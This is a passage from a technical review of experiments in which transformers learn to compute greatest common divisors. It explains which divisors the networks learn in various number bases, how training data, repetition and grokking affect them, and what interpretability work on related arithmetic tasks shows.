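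The same test explains the low counts for other prime bases. The only powers of 31 up to 100 are 1 and 31, and these are the two GCDs the base 31 network gets right. The only power of 997 up to 100 is 1, so a base 997 network can only get a GCD of 1 right on the stratified set.

In a composite base, some divisors show up in endings other than zeros. The final-digit checks described earlier for base 10 work in any base: if f divides Bⁿ, a number is divisible by f exactly when its last n digits form one of these endings:

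0, f, 2f, 3f, ..., Bⁿ − f

There are Bⁿ/f such endings. In base 10, the test for 5 has two endings, 0 and 5, and the test for 4 has 25 two-digit endings, from 00 to 96. A network that applies these tests to both integers and combines the results would follow all three rules.

Counting zeros doesn't fully explain the results in base 4, even though 4 has just one prime factor. A network that only counted zeros could identify only powers of 4, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64. The base 4 network also gets 2, 8 and 32 right, so it must be using some information about nonzero digits. To recognise a multiple of 2, for example, it has to treat a final 2 differently from a final 1 or 3.

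### How many digits the networks use

According to Charton, the networks in practice learn only the divisibility tests that need the last two digits. In base 210, for example, the network learns to test for divisibility by 4 but not 8, and in base 420 by 16 but not 32. Both examples fit, because 4 is the largest power of 2 that divides 210², and 16 is the largest that divides 420².

The limit doesn't fit base 10. Testing divisibility by 8 takes three digits in that base and testing divisibility by 16 takes four, but the base 10 network gets both right. The limit also fails in base 30, where 8 and 27 each need three digits. The table compares the powers of 2 that networks learned in several bases.

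| Base | Largest power of 2 learned | Final digits needed | Digits in 999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 6 | 20 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 30 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 60 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 210 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 420 | 16 | 2 | 3 |

So networks use more digits when the base is small. In bases 210 and 420, no number below a million has more than three digits, which means a test that needed three digits would need the whole number. A two-digit limit describes the larger bases in the table reasonably well, but it is not a general rule.

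The order in which networks learn GCDs suggests that both the number of digits and the rarity of a GCD matter. The base 30 network starts with the products of {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 9} and {1, 5}, which give 17 correct values. It then improves in sudden steps:

- Around epoch 50, it learns 25, and with it 50, 75 and 100.
- Around epoch 220, it learns 8, 24, 40 and 72.
- Around epoch 660, it learns 27 and 54.

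In base 30, the network learns a GCD of 25 much earlier than a GCD of 8, even though 8 is almost ten times as common. This is probably because checking divisibility by 25 takes only a number's last two digits, while checking divisibility by 8 takes the last three. Divisibility by 27 also takes three digits, and the network learns 8 before the rarer 27. Base 210 shows the effect of rarity alone, because 9, 25 and 49 all need two digits there. Charton reports that the network learns them in order of how common they are, with 9 at epoch 30, 25 at epoch 400 and 49 at epoch 500.

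The network learns several GCDs at each step because a new prime power immediately combines with the ones it already has. *Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), the manual for Charton's software, gives an example from very early in training. After one epoch in base 1000, a network got 8,323 of 10,000 random pairs right. All the correct answers were for GCDs of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 40, and it was right on at least 98.9% of the pairs with each of them.

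All eight values divide 1000, so the last base 1000 digit is enough to test for them. It would also be enough for 25, but the network got no pair with a GCD of 25 right. Rarity alone can't explain this, because 40 is a rarer GCD and the network got it right. A network that has learned to test for 8 and for 5 can combine the two tests to recognize 40, but it has to learn to test for 25 separately, because 25 is a new power of 5.

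With much longer training, networks in large bases can also learn primes that don't divide the base, a change related to grokking. This is why *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) cites 22 correct GCDs as Charton's best result for base 1000 with uniformly sampled inputs, while the base experiments gave 14.

### Deriving the accuracy from the rules

The rules also explain the accuracy figures. Suppose that a network is right exactly when the GCD is a product of primes dividing the base, with no limit on the powers. Its accuracy is then the total probability of those GCDs. In base 10 they are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and so on, which gives

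accuracy = (6/π²) × (1 + 1/2² + 1/4² + 1/5² + 1/8² + 1/10² + ...)

Each term is 1/k² for some k made of 2s and 5s. Every such k is a power of 2 times a power of 5, so the long sum is a product of two shorter ones:

(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ...) × (1 + 1/25 + 1/625 + ...) = 4/3 × 25/24

In general, the sum for a prime p is p²/(p² − 1), and therefore

accuracy = (6/π²) × [product of p²/(p² − 1) over the primes p that divide B]

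For base 10, the predicted accuracy is 0.608 × 4/3 × 25/24, or 84.4%, and the best network scored 84.7%. For base 15, the predicted accuracy is 0.608 × 9/8 × 25/24, or 71.2%, and the observed accuracy was 71.7%.

The appendix of the paper uses a different formula for bases with more than one prime factor. If A(p) is the accuracy for a single prime, the formula for two primes p and q is

A(B) = 1 − (π²/6) × (1 − A(p)) × (1 − A(q))

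With A(2) = 81.1% and A(5) = 63.3%, base 10 should score

1 − 1.645 × 0.189 × 0.367 = 88.6%

which is 3.9 points above the observed accuracy. For base 15, A(3) is 68.4%, and the formula gives 80.9%. The appendix prints 80.3%, but either figure is far above the observed 71.7%.

| Base | Observed | Direct sum | Printed in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91.5% | 91.2% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 84.7% | 84.4% | 88.6% |
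| 15 | 71.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| 30 | 94.7% | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| 210 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| 420 | 96.8% | 97.0% | 96.3% |

Unlearned powers can't account for the gap in base 10, though Charton suggests them as a reason networks may fall below the theoretical accuracy. Counting only powers of 2 up to 16 and powers of 5 up to 25 lowers the direct sum by about 0.1 points, because GCDs such as 32 and 64 are rare. The direct sum follows from the rules, and in five of the six bases it fits better than the appendix's formula for bases with several prime factors, which is given without a derivation and doesn't follow from the rules.

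The exception is base 210, where missing powers do matter. That network learned no power of 2 above 4, so it misses 8, a fairly common GCD. Counting only the powers it learned (2 and 4, 3 and 9, 5 and 25, 7 and 49) and their products lowers the predicted accuracy from 97.0% to 95.3%, close to the observed 95.5%.

Some observed figures are slightly higher than the direct sum. Charton attributes such differences to sampling error in the test set. Reporting the best of six experiments would also tend to raise the figures.

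This agreement is useful evidence because the rules came from the stratified test set but correctly predict accuracy on the natural one, which has a very different mix of GCDs.

### What 95% accuracy can hide

The networks in large prime bases always answer 1, which is correct for 61% of random pairs. In base 30, a network that correctly predicted only the GCDs from 1 to 6 would score 90.7%. The other 21 values on the base 30 list add only 4 points in total.

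The base 60 network is 95.0% accurate on new pairs, but it gets only 28 of the first 100 GCDs right and always fails on the other 72. The base 210 network is 95.5% accurate and gets 32 right. Someone who saw only these accuracies might conclude that the networks had learned to compute GCDs and made occasional mistakes. Charton calls accuracy on the natural set very misleading and uses the number of GCDs a network gets right as his main measure.

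These networks have learned to detect some divisors in any number, but not others. Testing on new examples is meant to catch memorisation, and the networks have not memorised pairs. More random pairs would not expose the gap, since they would contain the same few common GCDs. The stratified set does expose it, because it contains as many pairs with a GCD of 97 as with a GCD of 1.

### Model size and architecture

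Making the network larger hardly changed the results, although language models usually improve as they grow. Charton's smallest networks had one layer, vectors of 32 entries and about 300,000 parameters in base 10, and the largest had 24 layers and 714 million parameters. In base 30, the smallest network scored 93.3% and the largest 93.4%. In base 31, every size scored about 61%.

The rules can also explain small differences in accuracy between networks. Of the 18 networks of various sizes trained in base 30, five scored 94.6% or 94.7%, and the other 13 scored between 93.3% and 93.8%. By the direct sum, a base 30 network should score 93.4% if it has learned 4, 9 and 25, and 94.5% if it has also learned 8. The five higher-scoring networks had therefore probably learned to test for 8, and the others had not. This is inferred from accuracy alone, because Charton does not report which GCDs these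 networks got right. Too little capacity is unlikely to be the reason some networks missed 8, since the one with 714 million parameters seems to have missed it too.

The results don't depend on attention either. Charton trained two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a memory forward. He trained each kind at two widths, with four layers, for 500 epochs.

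| Base | Transformer | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 | 27 | 30 to 32 | 30 to 32 |
| 31 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 210 | 32 | 35 | 35 |
| 420 | 38 | 34 to 38 | 34 to 38 |

Each figure is the number of GCDs predicted correctly, given as a range where the two widths differed. The recurrent networks do slightly better than the transformer in bases 10, 30 and 210. There are 15 products of 2s and 5s up to 100, so in base 10 the recurrent networks have presumably learned 32 and 64 as well as the transformer's 13 values, which together are all the GCDs the rule about primes allows. They do no better than the transformer in base 31, where the rule allows only 1 and 31.

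## How training data changes what a GCD network learns

Which GCDs the network got right depended heavily on its training examples, and little on its size or on whether it was a transformer or a recurrent network. Charton trained some networks for much longer and trained others on data with more small operands (the two input integers) or more large outcomes (their GCDs). These experiments also test his three rules, since a good description of the learned procedure should still hold when a network learns more.

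### Primes that the network learns late

One network in base 1000, trained on uniformly sampled operands, got 13 GCDs right after 84 epochs, all of them products of 2s and 5s. The training loss then stayed flat for about 100 epochs. At epoch 188 the network was right on 0.2% of pairs with a GCD of 3, and at epoch 193 it was right on 93% of them. It was trained on only about 100,000 such pairs in those five epochs. By epoch 220 it got 22 GCDs right: the original 13 and nine multiples of 3, from 3 to 75.

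Since 3 doesn't divide 1000, Charton had to change the rule about primes so that the correct values can have small primes as factors, as well as primes that divide the base. The other two rules still hold. When the GCD is 42, the network now answers 6, the largest value on its longer list that divides 42.

The arithmetic of base 1000 suggests why 3 takes so long. A number below a million has at most two base 1000 digits, a and b, and

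1000a + b = 999a + (a + b)

Since 3 divides 999, it divides 1000a + b exactly when it divides a + b. The network therefore has to combine both digits to test divisibility by 3, whereas the last digit alone determines divisibility by 2 or 5. In base 10 it would have to combine up to six digits, which may be why networks trained on uniform operands learned primes like 3 only in large bases.

Charton found the same delay in 16 large bases. In base 625, a network learned 5 and 25 within five epochs but 2 only at epoch 634. In base 4913, which is 17³, a network learned 2 at epoch 54, 3 at epoch 138, 4 at epoch 648 and 5 at epoch 873. Networks usually learned smaller primes first, but one of two networks in base 2401 learned 3 before 2.

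Small primes raise accuracy a great deal because their multiples are common. In base 2023, which is 7 × 17², accuracy rose from 63% to 91% as the network learned 2, 3 and 4. The rules predict both figures:

(6/π²) × (1 + 1/7²) × (1 + 1/17²) = 62%

62% × (1 + 1/2² + 1/4²) × (1 + 1/3²) = 91%

### Grokking without overfitting

Charton calls this late learning "grokking", a term that Alethea Power and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their networks fitted a small training set perfectly, did badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly did well on those too. The GCD networks can't follow that pattern because they train on new pairs throughout, so they have no fixed training set to overfit. Charton acknowledges this and says the similarity is that the networks improve suddenly after the training loss has stagnated for a long time.

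A plateau followed by a sudden gain can occur without overfitting. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) analysed a toy network that reads T random vectors, each with d entries, and must output a fixed transformation of the last one. The network must learn both the transformation and where to attend. At first it attends equally to all T vectors, so the last one gets only 1/T of its attention and the transformation improves slowly. Attending more to the last vector doesn't reduce the loss until the transformation is partly right. Once both have begun to improve, each speeds up the other and the loss drops suddenly. The plateau's length is roughly proportional to T√d.

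Learning to test for divisibility by 3 could involve a similar deadlock. Computing each digit's remainder on division by 3 doesn't help the network until it combines the remainders, and combining them doesn't help until they are correct. Nobody has checked this in a GCD network.

### More small operands and more large GCDs

When operands are uniform between 1 and a million, 90% of them are above 100,000, and a network almost never sees an easy pair such as (6, 9). Charton therefore drew a number x uniformly between 0 and log(1,000,000) and rounded eˣ to the nearest integer, which gives approximately

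P(operand = n) = c/n

One-digit and six-digit operands are now equally common. Both operands are below 100 in 11% of the training pairs, up from about one pair in a hundred million. The test sets don't change, and the distribution of GCDs in the training data stays about as uneven as before.

He adjusted the outcomes separately, by choosing the GCD first and then building a pair that has it, with

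P(GCD = k) = C/k for k from 1 to 100, where 1/C = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/100

Among uniform random pairs, the probability that the GCD is k is proportional to 1/k². Making it proportional to 1/k instead lowers the share of pairs with a GCD of 1 from 61% to 19% and makes a GCD of 97 about 30 times as common.

The table shows how many GCDs the network predicts correctly for each combination. Each figure is the best of a few runs, and the runs with log-uniform operands were longer.

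| Base | Neither change | Log-uniform outcomes | Log-uniform operands | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 25 | 17 |
| 10 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 65 |
| 31 | 2 | 2 | 44 | 64 |
| 420 | 38 | 47 | 59 | 88 |
| 1000 | 22 | 31 | 71 | 91 |
| 2401 | 14 | 16 | 73 | 89 |

Small operands make much more difference than balanced outcomes. In base 31, small operands raised the count from 2 to 44, while balancing the outcomes didn't raise it. With small operands, networks in small bases also quickly learn primes that don't divide the base. In base 10, a network learned 3 by epoch 25, 7 by epoch 220 and 11 by epoch 750.

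Charton compares small pairs to multiplication tables. He thinks the network memorises these easy cases and that this helps it learn the hard ones. Another possible explanation is that small operands have fewer digits, so a test that needs the whole number has less to combine. Both explanations fit the results, and he reports no experiment that distinguishes them.

Balancing the outcomes helps by giving the network more examples of rare GCDs, but it is unreliable on its own. Networks learned new primes or prime powers outside the base's own factors in only 9 of 35 bases. In base 10,000, one network predicted 62 GCDs correctly and another only 40, and in base 2023 the best count fell from 16 to 11. A milder change is to spread just 5% of the training pairs equally over the GCDs. With it, a base 30 network predicted 27 GCDs correctly after 175 epochs instead of 660, but it didn't help in large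 bases.

When the GCDs in the training data were log-uniformly distributed, a base 30 network learned 29 and 31 before smaller primes such as 7. Both have simple digit tests in base 30, though Charton finds the order counter-intuitive. A number is divisible by 29 if and only if the sum of its digits is, as with 9 in base 10. The test for 31 uses the alternating sum of the digits, as with 11 in base 10.

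### The values that remain wrong

With log-uniform operands, the best networks still got 27 of the first 100 GCDs wrong. Charton lists the errors for bases 1024, 2401 and 2744:

| True GCD | Answer |
|---|---|
| The 16 primes from 29 to 97 | 1 |
| 58, 62, 74, 82, 86, 94 | 2 |
| 87, 93 | 3 |
| 49 | 7 |
| 81 | 27 |
| 98 | 14 |

Every answer is the one the rules predict.

The list can't be exact for all three bases, because the reported counts for bases 1024 and 2744 are 71 and 72, which means 29 and 28 errors. It would also be odd for a base 2401 network to miss 49, since 2401 is 49² and a number's last digit in that base shows whether 49 divides it. Networks trained on uniform operands in that base did learn 49.

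When both distributions are log-uniform, the best networks get 91 of the GCDs up to 100 right, missing only the nine primes from 59 to 97. The rules predict an answer of 1 for each of these, since 1 is the only smaller divisor of a prime. Charton raised the count to 92 in six bases by making the probability of a GCD of k proportional to 1/√k.

Predicting more GCDs correctly doesn't always make a network more accurate on random pairs. In base 1000, balancing the outcomes as well as the operands raised the number of correctly predicted GCDs from 71 to 91, but accuracy fell from 99.1% to 97.9%. A network that was always right on those 91 values would score about 99.3%, so this one must make occasional mistakes on common GCDs. In base 2, accuracy fell to 16.5% because the training data had too few pairs with a GCD of 1 for the network to learn that value.

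The rules also fail briefly while a network is learning a new value. With log-uniform operands, learning a prime or prime power takes several epochs. During that time, the network outputs the old answer for some pairs and the new answer for others. For example, while it is learning 49, it outputs 7 for some pairs whose GCD is 49 and 49 for the rest.

### When every GCD is equally common

Charton also trained base 10 networks on a fully balanced set of outcomes, with uniform operands and every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common. Their accuracy on random pairs jumped up and down between epochs. In one network, it fell from 81% at epoch 266 to 6% at epoch 267. The table shows that network's most common answers in five successive epochs.

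| True GCD | Epoch 266 | Epoch 267 | Epoch 268 | Epoch 269 | Epoch 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 9, 11, 13, 17, 19 | 1 | 19 | 73 | 7 | 13 |
| 2, 6, 14, 18 | 2 | 66 | 26 | 62 | 66 |
| 4, 12 | 44 | 4 | 4 | 44 | 4 |
| 5, 15 | 5 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 5 |

The groups don't change, although the answers look chaotic. The network treats GCDs of 1, 3, 7 and 9 alike in every epoch, as the earlier base 10 networks did, because neither 2 nor 5 divides any of them. Its answer always belongs to the right group. At epoch 267, it split its answers for the group containing 1 between 19 and 11, but it did so for every GCD in the group.

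Accuracy fell because the network's answers for two groups of GCDs changed from 1 and 2 to 19 and 66. It then got every pair with a GCD of 1 or 2 wrong, and these make up about 76% of random pairs. The number of GCDs it got right stayed at 14 because each group's answer is right for exactly one GCD, whichever member the network picks. That number rises only when a group splits, and it rose in steps from 10 to 17 over the full training run.

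The training distribution determines whether one member of a group is a better answer than the others. For the group that neither 2 nor 5 divides, the shares work out as follows:

| GCD distribution in training | Share of the group with GCD 1 | Share with GCD 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, proportional to 1/k² | 84% | 9% |
| Log-uniform, proportional to 1/k | 40% | 13% |
| Equal | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the first two cases, a network that can't distinguish the members does best by answering 1. The rule that it outputs the largest known divisor therefore depends partly on the training data, in which the smallest member of each group is the most common. When the 40 members are equally common, no answer is better than any other, and small changes in the weights can determine which one the network outputs.

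So the network learns how to group pairs separately from which number to output for each group. The evidence is good, because the outputs changed every epoch while the groups stayed the same. The network may have changed less internally than the drop from 81% to 6% suggests. If it gives all 40 members nearly the same probability, a tiny shift is enough to change the most likely answer. Charton reports the answers but not their probabilities.

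### Many correct answers without simple rules

In base 1000, a network trained on equally common GCDs eventually learned to use primes that don't divide the base. By epoch 180, it had sorted pairs into 14 groups using only factors of 2 and 5. It separated multiples of 11 around epoch 220, multiples of 3 by epoch 260, and multiples of 7 by epoch 400. It learned 11 before 3 even though multiples of 3 were more common in training.

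As the number of groups grew, the network stopped giving a single answer for each. At epoch 400, it gave 18 different answers to pairs with a GCD of 1, and it gave no answer for more than 13% of those pairs. All 18 were primes from 11 to 97, so it almost never gave the correct answer, 1. Charton concludes that the rules no longer describe the network at this stage.

The network still learned individual GCDs, starting with the largest, which belong to the smallest groups. By epoch 740 it got 95 of the first 100 GCDs right. It did worst on GCDs of 1, 2 and 3, with 43%, 74% and 85% of pairs correct. Those three values make up 83% of random pairs, so its accuracy on the natural test set could be at most about 60%, slightly lower than that of a network that always answered 1.

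Charton trained networks in larger bases for 1,200 epochs on data in which all GCDs were equally common. The best networks in bases 2023, 2187, 4913 and 10,000 got 99 GCDs right, but the best in base 2209 got only 57. His table of these runs lists 71 for base 1000, although he reports 95 elsewhere. Surprisingly, log-uniform operands usually lowered the count when all GCDs were equally common. The highest counts in the study therefore come from networks whose answers no known rule predicts.

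### Repeating the same examples

In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Julia Kempe kept the uniform operands and the natural distribution of outcomes but showed the network the same pairs many times. All the networks used base 1000. The table gives the average count for five networks, most of them after about a billion training examples.

| Distinct pairs | Correct GCD count |
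|---|---|
| 1 million | 21 |
| 5 million | about 38 |
| 25 million | 62 |
| 50 million | 60 |
| 100 million | 37 |
| Unlimited | 27 |

The networks given 25 million pairs trained on each one about 42 times and did far better than those given new pairs throughout. Networks given 1 or 5 million pairs learned faster at first but then overfitted, and their counts stopped rising. A count of 62 is far more than products of 2s and 5s can account for, so repetition must have helped the networks learn other primes. Charton and Kempe don't list which values these networks got right or check whether the rules hold for them.

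Repeating a small part of the data worked even better. Charton and Kempe picked 50,000 pairs at random from 100 million and drew a quarter of all training examples from them. In 600 million training examples, the network saw each of those pairs about 3,000 times and each of the others about 4.5 times. The average count was 69, compared with 27 or 37 without the repeated subset (the paper's text and a figure caption give different numbers). With an unlimited supply of other pairs, the repeated subset raised the count from 25 to 67.

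The repeated pairs had to appear in the same batches as the others. The network updated its weights after each batch of 64 examples, and when each batch contained pairs from only one set, the count never rose above 15.

Charton and Kempe conclude that choosing the repeated pairs carefully brings little or no benefit. Most of the selection methods they tried support this, including repeating only pairs with large GCDs. But repeating pairs with log-uniform operands and outcomes gave the best average, 72.6, compared with 69.4 for the best random set. The fastest of these networks reached 60 correct values after 88 million examples, while the fastest with a random set needed 373 million. Careful selection may therefore affect training speed more than the final count.

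### Why repetition might help, and how far the results extend

In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in simpler tasks. In one, each input has 20 entries, each either 1 or −1, and the network has to output the product of six of them without being told which six. Training took 1,500 steps on 16,384 examples, but more than 2,000 on all of the roughly one million possible inputs. Each step on the small set also took much less computation.

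They attribute the advantage of small datasets to chance imbalances in a small sample. By their account, repeated training on such a sample makes the later layer's weights grow faster, which speeds up learning in the first layer. Training first on random labels gave a similar speed-up, even though random labels contain no information about the task. Adjusting each layer's initial weights or learning rate reduced the advantage of small datasets and sometimes removed it.

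Liu and colleagues did not test GCDs, but if the same thing happens in GCD networks, the repeated pairs help because of their effect on the weights, not because of the information they contain about divisors. That would fit the finding that repeating randomly chosen pairs works. It doesn't obviously explain why repeated and new pairs have to be in the same batch.

The theory of plateaus is another possible explanation. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the important vector with the same fixed vector in a proportion p of their examples, which shortened the plateau by a factor of about √(p²d + (1 − p)²). With d = 64 and p = 0.5, the plateau would be about a quarter as long. The network learns where to attend from the repeated case, which it learns quickly, and this helps it learn the other cases faster. The researchers warn that the advantage is temporary, because too much repetition slows later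 learning and can cause overfitting.

Changing the distribution of training examples doesn't help in every arithmetic task. *Transformers know more than they can tell* tested networks on a calculation from the Collatz problem, which repeats one operation k times and then halves the result as often as possible. Large values of k are rare, like large GCDs. Making them more common in training hardly helped in even bases and sharply reduced accuracy in odd ones. In base 9, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 0.3% with log-uniform k and to 0.1% with uniform k. The researchers call this a significant departure from the GCD results.

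Sudden learning of related cases also seems to occur outside GCD. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) trained networks to find the remainder when a power is divided by a number called the modulus. Performance rose suddenly for all four multiples of 23 in the permitted range of moduli, much as the GCD networks learned 3 and its multiples together.

Results on repetition in language models are mixed. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on long worked solutions improves more reliably from more passes over the data than from more examples. Solutions with wrong answers often worked as well as correct ones, which resembles the result with random labels. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that repetition does damage when models first learn from web text. With repeated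 documents held at 10% of the training text, the harm depended on both the number of repeats and the size of the repeated set.

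## What is known about the inside of GCD networks

Charton's three rules describe which answer a network gives, but he also claims that his experiments reveal the network's algorithm, which he calls a sieve.

### The sieve

The name recalls the sieve of Eratosthenes, an ancient method for finding primes. One lists the whole numbers from 2, keeps 2 and crosses out its other multiples, then repeats this with each remaining number in turn. In Charton's version, the network sorts pairs of integers into classes by the known divisors they share, and each newly learned prime splits the existing classes. In base 2, for example, the network starts with classes for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Learning to test for 3 splits each of them and adds classes for 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96. The network now answers 12 for a pair with a GCD of 12, where it used to answer 4. Charton expects a network would eventually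 learn every GCD this way.

This account fits the sudden steps in the learning curves, but the comparison with the sieve of Eratosthenes is loose. The sieve crosses out 4 along with the other multiples of 2, whereas GCD networks have to learn 4 separately. In base 2023, one network learned 2 at epoch 205 but did not learn 4 until epoch 599.

A bigger limitation is that the sieve describes what happens over hundreds of epochs of training, not the steps a finished network takes to classify a pair of integers. A network could learn its classes in the sieve's order and still use any of several methods to classify a new pair.

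Charton's other claim, that the algorithm is unrelated to Euclid's, has much better support. Compare how Euclid's algorithm handles (21, 14) and (30, 20):

21 = 1 × 14 + 7, then 14 = 2 × 7 + 0

30 = 1 × 20 + 10, then 20 = 2 × 10 + 0

Euclid's algorithm takes the same number of steps when both integers are multiplied by the same number. A network that used the algorithm, or just its first few steps, should therefore do about as well on pairs with a GCD of 7 as on pairs with a GCD of 10. But the base 10 network gets essentially every pair with a GCD of 10 right and every pair with a GCD of 7 wrong.

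The argument is weaker for the networks that get 95 or more GCDs right, because their answers follow no known rules. But one of them did worst on GCDs of 1, 2 and 3, and there is no obvious reason why a network using Euclid's algorithm would do that.

### Two procedures with the same answers

Based on the networks' outputs, Charton suggests two ways a network might compute the GCD from the digits. In composite bases, it might check whether each divisor it has learned divides both integers, then output the largest that does. In prime bases, it might count final zeros, and the equivalent in base 10 would be to find the powers of 2 and 5 separately.

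Both procedures give 40 for the pair (160, 120). The base 10 network has learned 13 divisors. Of these, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 40 divide both integers, 16 and 80 divide only 160, and 25, 50 and 100 divide neither. The largest that divides both is 40.

The alternative is to work with one prime at a time:

| Prime | Highest known power dividing 160 | Highest known power dividing 120 | Smaller of the two |
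|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying the entries in the last column gives 8 × 5 = 40. The network hasn't learned that 32 divides 160 or that 3 divides 120, but neither fact affects this answer.

The two procedures give the same answer for every pair with a GCD up to 100. A product of 2s and 5s divides both integers exactly when its power of 2 and its power of 5 both do, so the largest such product is the largest shared power of 2 times the largest shared power of 5. The finished network's answers alone therefore cannot show which procedure it uses.

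Networks learn a new prime power and its products together, which hints that they combine separate tests for prime powers. But a test for 50 might reuse the tests for 2 and 25, so the order of learning doesn't settle whether they do.

Other results suggest that the last step may be a lookup rather than arithmetic. When every GCD was equally common in training, a base 10 network kept grouping pairs into the same classes but changed its answers from epoch to epoch. A network that multiplied prime powers, or picked the largest divisor that passed its test, would always have answered 1 for pairs with no known common factor. This network seems to have recognised the class and then looked up a learned answer. *Transformers know more than they can tell* similarly describes the earlier GCD networks as mapping each class to its most common outcome. If that is right, the main open question is how a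 network recognises the class.

### What internal evidence looks like

Networks can solve the same task by different mechanisms. One example is modular addition, which means adding a and b and taking the remainder after division by a fixed prime p. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found that a one-layer transformer did this with rotations, by converting a and b to angles and adding them. For each possible answer c, it then subtracted the angle for c, so that the correct c got the highest logit.

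Researchers later named this the "clock" algorithm. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks can also learn a different algorithm, which they called "pizza", and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. Both algorithms solve the task, so researchers can't tell from correct sums alone which one a network has learned.

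The evidence for the clock came from the network's weights and activations. The output matrix used only about ten directions, each matching a sine or cosine at one of five frequencies. The MLP's activations contained the sines and cosines of a + b at those same frequencies.

There seems to be no published study that probes or patches a trained GCD network. Two recent pieces of work come close to the subject without filling the gap:

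- *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes a transformer that computes GCDs, but the researchers apparently wrote its weights directly instead of training them. Six attention heads each read one digit and multiply it by its place value. This shows one way a transformer can read whole numbers, not what training produces.
- *How Would You Do Math If You Only Had Matrices?*, an informal draft, describes a program that uses a language model's activations to work out that the task is a GCD and which two numbers are involved. Ordinary Python code then computes the answer, so the experiment doesn't show how a network would do it.

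### Patching a network trained on modular exponentiation

*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* provides the closest evidence about the inside of GCD networks. Its networks have four layers and eight heads, like Charton's, but their internal vectors are half as long. They receive integers a, b and c, with c at most 100, and must find the remainder when aᵇ is divided by c.

Accuracy jumped suddenly for the multiples of 23, and the researchers also saw the multiples of 31, 39 and 47 improve together. To see whether the network represented such numbers alike, they used PCA to plot its token vectors before and after the jump for 23. They looked for groups based on parity, lowest prime factor, shared multiples and several other properties, but found no clear groups. The shared structure could still lie in later layers, or in directions that PCA doesn't pick out.

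The researchers then patched the decoder's attention heads one at a time and kept those that changed the network's predictions by more than a set amount. They report that the final layer's heads alone match the full network's accuracy on ordinary exponentiation, where aᵇ is smaller than c, so no reduction is needed.

This result is weaker than it sounds. With c at most 100, only 15 combinations of a and b, both at least 2, give a power small enough to need no reduction, so a network could memorise them. The paper also describes the prompts inconsistently, saying elsewhere that c was smaller than aᵇ, which would make reduction necessary. The researchers patched only self-attention heads in the decoder, the half of the network that writes the answer. Much of the calculation could happen in the encoder, which reads the three integers, or in the MLPs, all of which ran normally throughout.

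GCD networks show the same sudden, shared improvement, but the circuit found for modular exponentiation does not carry over to them. The step in modular exponentiation most like a divisibility test is the reduction modulo c, which the patched prompts were meant to leave out.

The study also shows that a network's outputs can wrongly suggest a fixed rule. At one point in training, a network answered 19 on all 10,012 test examples whose correct answer was 91, but those examples contained only 512 different inputs. When the researchers removed the duplicates and generated more inputs, the most common answer became 1, and the network gave 19 only for frequently sampled inputs. Charton's test pairs are much less likely to repeat, because he drew both integers from large ranges.

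### Output analysis on the Collatz problem

Charton and Ashvni Narayanan applied the same method to the Collatz problem in *Transformers know more than they can tell*. Their networks take an odd number n, replace it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halve it until it is odd again. Starting from 53, this gives

53 → 80 → 40 → 20 → 10 → 5

with one step up and four halvings, so the correct output is 5. The researchers trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32.

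As with GCDs, the networks learned one class of inputs at a time. The numbers in a class all need the same number of steps up and the same number of halvings, and the last binary digits of n determine both counts. The errors are also regular. The base 27 network learned to halve up to three times after a single step up. If a number needs more halvings, the network almost always stops after three, so by this rule it would answer 10 for 53. In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers are exactly the correct answer multiplied by a small power of 2, such as 2, 4 or 8.

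The researchers claim in the abstract to give a full account of the algorithms the networks learned, but they also write that how networks in odd bases obtain the last binary digits of a number "remains a mystery". In an odd base, just telling whether a number is odd or even requires every digit. It is also unexplained how some GCD networks learn to test for divisibility by 2 in base 625 or by 3 in base 1000.

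Charton and Narayanan tested the possible explanation that the networks first convert the number to binary. They trained new networks only to convert numbers between bases, and 8 of 108 learned to do it reliably, all in easy cases such as base 4 to base 2. They concluded that this refutes the explanation.

That conclusion goes too far, because a Collatz network needs only the last few binary digits, while the conversion networks had to produce up to 40. The same study also shows that networks can fail to learn part of a task on its own even though they learn it as part of the whole. Networks trained to predict only the number of steps up and halvings in odd bases never learned to answer anything but one of each. In most of the same bases, networks trained on the full calculation learned to distinguish several cases. Training a new network on a proposed step is therefore a poor substitute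 for looking for that step inside the original network.

### Remainders in a language model

One number divides another exactly when the remainder is zero, and at least one language model represents numbers by their remainders. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B places each number on several circles, one for each divisor. The number 17 is at position 1 on the circle for 2, position 2 on the circle for 5 and position 7 on the circle for 10. To add two numbers, the model adds their positions on each circle separately. It uses the same method for months, computing six months after August as month 14 and then converting that to February.

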